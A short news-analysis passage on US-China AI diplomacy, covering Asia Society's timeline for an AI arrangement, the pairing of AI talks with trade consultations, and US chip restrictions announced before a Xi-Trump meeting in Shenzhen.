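Asia Society expects a workable arrangement, with technical experts, political oversight and a few limited confidence-building measures, to take at least one to two years to build. That is a long time in AI, and the American officials involved may change after the 2028 presidential election.

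Holding the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations is useful because the trade officials already meet regularly and can reach both presidents. But the same officials argue about chips, which Fudan University calls the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity about AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump as planned and asked for closer coordination on AI safety, rather than suspending the AI talks in response.
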